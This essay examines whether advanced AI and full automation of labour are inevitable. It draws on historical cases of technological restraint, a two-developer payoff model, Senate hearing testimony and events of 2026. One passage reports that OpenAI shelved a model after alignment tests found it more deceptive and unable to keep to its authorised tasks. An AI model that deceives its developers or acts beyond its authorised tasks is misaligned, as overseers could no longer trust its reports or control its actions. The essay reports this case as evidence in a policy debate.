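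In all three cases, a government was trying to control a technology that already existed. Britain, for example, was using the machines it refused to export. These cases show how hard it is to stop a useful technology from spreading, but they don't test whether countries could agree not to develop one. Nuclear weapons are therefore the only historical example in the essay that bears directly on development.

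Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but they argue that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to bring a country much advantage. This answer is reasonable, though it narrows the claim from every feasible technology to those with large and fast rewards. The claim could also become circular if people decide that a technology's rewards were too small only after seeing that nobody built it, so it is a real prediction only if they judge the rewards beforehand.

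The authors do make that judgement beforehand for AI. They argue that a machine could in principle do any task, so AI could raise productivity in almost every part of the economy, and a country that did without it would quickly fall far behind. If they are right about the size of the reward, the case for inevitability is much stronger for AI than it was for cloning.

The last step of the argument goes from AI in general to AI that replaces workers entirely. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can clean faster, but someone still has to be in the room. With fully autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners. They expect the same of almost every job, so that tools that only assist people will lose out in the long run.

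The example explains why an employer would prefer the robots once they are good and cheap enough, but not why a government couldn't tax them or require a person in some jobs. That part of the argument has to rely on competition between countries, which would matter more for some jobs than others. A country that insisted on human judges would probably give up much less to its rivals than one that insisted on human factory workers. The argument therefore supports widespread automation better than it supports the automation of virtually all jobs.

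### Waiting for others

Barnett and colleagues also apply the argument to their own company. They write that their only real choice is whether to speed up full automation themselves or let someone else start it. Their position includes the more modest claim that if one developer holds back, another will build the technology anyway.

The modest claim, that a single developer cannot prevent a technology from being built, is easier to defend because it could be true even if governments were able to stop every developer at once. The history of inventors independently arriving at the same invention supports it well, at least where several developers have the money and skill to build the technology.

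Even if full automation is inevitable, that alone does not justify helping to build it. If a developer's decision made no difference, that would be no more a reason to build than to abstain. Barnett and colleagues think the decision matters because a company can make full automation arrive sooner, and they accept that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology. Whether to hurry then depends on whether full automation would be good. They argue separately that it would be, since it could bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

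Someone could accept all the premises about the inevitability of automation, expect it to go badly, and conclude that people should delay it as long as possible. To justify building the technology anyway, a developer who shares that fear must also assume that whoever took its place would do more harm.

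## The case that societies can decline a technology, advanced AI included

People who want to delay advanced AI don't have to show that nobody will ever build it. If a ban lasted fifty years, most of the adults who argued for it would never live with the technology. But supporters of the inevitability claim rarely say when the technology will arrive, so even a fifty-year ban wouldn't contradict them.

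### What would count against the claim

Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, objects that no evidence could refute the Mechanize essay. He compares its view of technology to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. A supporter of the essay could answer that Mexico City is now full of cars, but if that is a good answer, no history could count against the essay's view.

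A testable claim that a technology is inevitable would name the technology, a deadline and the obstacles it would have to overcome. For example, someone might predict that a developer will train a more powerful AI model within ten years even if the United States and China both ban such training. Nobody has tried such a ban, so the best evidence comes from other technologies.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people wrongly treat any delay that isn't permanent as worthless. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have held back out of caution or moral objection, including nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Restraint can be a terrible mistake, as when American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a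 year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939.

These examples show that technologies with large benefits aren't always developed quickly. Most of them are weaker evidence that societies can refuse a technology altogether, since penicillin and nuclear power were both eventually developed.

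In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas looks for cases where governments refused a technology, including military technology, where competition should be fiercest. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas thinks people undercount such cases because unbuilt technologies end up in footnotes, and because it is easy to assume afterwards that they would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes right, and Maas accepts that many of the cases are explained by cost, doubts about viability or political infighting, and that treaties, public opinion or worries about risk seem to have mattered in only a few.

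The abandoned nuclear programmes are the most useful of these cases, because Mechanize chose nuclear weapons as its main example of a technology that nobody could forgo. Most governments that considered building the bomb decided against it. But some of them had the protection of an ally's bombs, and their decisions did not prevent the bomb from existing. These cases show that a country can go without a decisive weapon for decades, but not that the whole world can.

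### Embryos, mirror bacteria and supersonic jets

Heritable genome editing means starting a pregnancy with sperm, eggs or embryos whose DNA has been changed, so that the child may pass the changes on. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that his team had done this. China jailed him and later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. A 2020 survey of national policies, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

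The restraint still held in 2026, though under some pressure. In July, Japan's parliament made implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable genome editing in 2025, and a national consultation on whether to allow the practice began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Three startups had considered editing embryos for pregnancies, and one of them closed in March (Undark, 2026). New work on editing embryos from a Columbia University laboratory led the biologist Paul Knoepfler to call for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

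Embryo editing has not become part of ordinary fertility treatment. Someone did edit embryos and start a pregnancy in 2018, but that person went to prison, and governments responded with criminal penalties. The inevitability claim came true only in a literal sense, since people who call a technology inevitable usually mean more than a single use.

Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making such bacteria, warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise them. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong evidence of safety emerged. The scientists acted before the technology was feasible, which is the kind of restraint that opponents of advanced AI want. But they thought mirror bacteria were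 at least a decade away, so in 2026 nobody can tell whether the refusal will last.

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted much longer. Regulators imposed it in 1973 because of sonic booms, and 52 years passed before President Trump ordered them in June 2025 to lift it and set noise limits instead. Supporters of the inevitability claim can say that the ban only delayed the technology, but the delay has lasted most of an adult lifetime, and no airline offers supersonic flights in 2026. The ban isn't the only reason, because Concorde, which flew mainly over the Atlantic, was also very expensive to run.

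Supporters of the inevitability claim can fairly reply that the technologies in all three cases offered much less than AI does. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one reason to wait at least ten years. A country that bans embryo editing is unlikely to fall behind its rivals any time soon, and supersonic flights would save some passengers only a few hours. Maas concedes part of this, noting that past restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

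The cases therefore refute the claim that people build and widely use everything they can, but they provide little evidence about whether people would decline a technology with large and immediate rewards. Grace answers that the harm has to be counted against the rewards. If an AI system would probably kill the people who built it, it is worth less than nothing to them, however much it could earn first. Whether AI is more tempting than embryo editing then depends on how dangerous it is and whether its developers believe it is dangerous.

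### Two developers

Competition might lead even developers who see the danger to build. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each decide whether to build a risky AI system. Each cell gives the first developer's payoff, followed by the second's.

| | Second holds back | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the second builds, the first gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for the first either way, and the second faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither built.

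Suppose a government fines each developer 2 points for building. A developer that builds alone then scores 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If the other developer builds, building scores −1, less than the 0 for holding back. Both developers therefore hold back. The system is as feasible as before, so feasibility and competition alone don't determine what the developers will do. Their choice also depends on the penalty, which people can change.

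Supporters of the inevitability claim can reply that nobody can fine a foreign rival. In this example, the fine has to exceed 1 point even if inspectors catch every violator. If they catch only half, the average penalty is half the fine, so the fine has to exceed 2. If they catch a quarter, it has to exceed 4. The required fine also rises with the payoff from building alone. If that payoff were 10, the fine would have to exceed 7 even with perfect inspection.

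This is a serious problem for any agreement on AI, because no authority has the power over both American and Chinese developers that insurers have over American doctors. Each government would need to be able to check what the other's developers were doing, and to believe that the other would penalize it for breaking the agreement. Those conditions are hard to meet, but that doesn't make advanced AI inevitable.

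Grace doubts that AI developers are in this kind of race. In one of her models, building costs each side 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything, which is a loss of 10 units each. If the other side holds back, building is worth −1 on average and holding back is worth 0. If the other side builds, building is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does.

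The result depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building is always better if that chance is below 45 per cent, and always worse if it is above 90 per cent. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, so the ordinary race would continue. But Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up, and 10 units is a small loss to assign to extinction. If extinction counted as a loss of 100, copying would become the best policy at about 8 per cent, in the middle of the researchers' range.

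### How a belief could make itself true

When each developer does best by copying the other, it should build if it expects its rival to build and hold back if it expects restraint. Believing that advanced AI is inevitable could then help bring it about. In the two-developer table, that belief doesn't change either developer's best choice, because building is better whatever the other does.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable reinforces itself. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough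 powerful competitors believed it was.

They also argue that strong predictions about AGI rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that technical progress will stay exponential. Rapid progress in AI since they wrote has made doubts about feasibility less persuasive, but their point about competition doesn't depend on them. Its weakness is that they don't measure how much the belief adds to a race that money and military rivalry would encourage anyway.

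*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Rachel Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI is inevitable, that it has enormous benefits, and that American companies must lead in it.

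William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability leads senators to dismiss limits on AI. Some senators did talk this way at the hearings, but that doesn't show that the witnesses persuaded them. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the image from Dally's testimony. Leach presents representative passages without counting how often each theme came up. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. She counts the testimony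 of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an example of this logic, though she acknowledges that he never explicitly called AI inevitable.

Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen, partly because there were no rules. As a senator, he could help make them, so unlike a weather forecaster, he had some influence over what he was predicting.

Leach also notices that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both can be true if the witnesses meant that the world will get AI anyway and that regulation would only make America lose its lead. But in that case they were arguing about who builds AI first, and their evidence that nobody can stop it was mostly that other countries would keep developing it.

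Someone can expect AI to be enormously powerful without thinking it is unstoppable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text from each of three camps in the AI debate and argue that all three camps narrow the choice of policies by treating AI's path as fixed. This description fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text badly. The institute expects misaligned superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, but it also calls for international action to halt or strictly control development, which would be pointless if it thought nobody could stop AI.

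### What happened in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

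OpenAI showed technological restraint when it held back a model it had already built, even though it had a commercial reason to sell the model and competitors were not going to wait. People who think companies can never hold back under such pressure have to explain this decision.

But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Supporters of the inevitability claim can fairly say that the decision held up one product for only weeks and did not stop the development of more powerful models. The case is evidence that a company can refuse to release a particular system when it expects to have a better one soon, but we can learn little from it about whether a company would stop developing such systems altogether.

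That same September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

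Both sides can use this too. If the leaders meant what they said, they resemble the developers in the table, who would each prefer joint restraint to a race. But a leader can support a slowdown in public while continuing to build. The lawsuit also shows how competition law might hinder joint restraint. If restraint exposed each developer to damages worth 2 points, each developer's payoff would fall from 3 to 1, and neither would gain anything over a race. Supporters of the inevitability claim can point to this as another obstacle to cooperation. Opponents can answer that Congress could change the law, and that the subscribers have so far only made an allegation.

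### Order, timing and form

Stopping a technology for good is the hardest kind of control. People may have more influence over when it arrives, what comes before it and what form it takes. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters. European alphabets were small, and the technique changed Europe much faster.

Mechanize accepts that technologies can be delayed but thinks the order in which they arrive and the form they take are largely fixed. Drago, who co-founded the startup Workshop Labs, thinks people can deliberately develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argues that there is no technical reason why tools for attacking computers have to come before tools for defending them.

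Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it now competes on cost. He wants a similar effort for AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He thinks a small number of talented researchers could make a difference, because AI companies are so short of them that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars.

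The comparison with renewable energy is only partly convincing. Solar panels could replace coal because customers get the same electricity from either. But a tool that a cleaner has to operate does not meet the needs of an employer who wants rooms cleaned without hiring cleaners. Assistive AI would need to do something better than full automation, or governments would have to favour it with taxes and rules, as many did with renewable energy.

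Drago expects workers to pay for tools that keep them employable, but they can do so only while they have wages. If automation comes first, many of them will lose their incomes before the tools exist. Delaying automation by even a few years could therefore affect which kind of AI people end up with.
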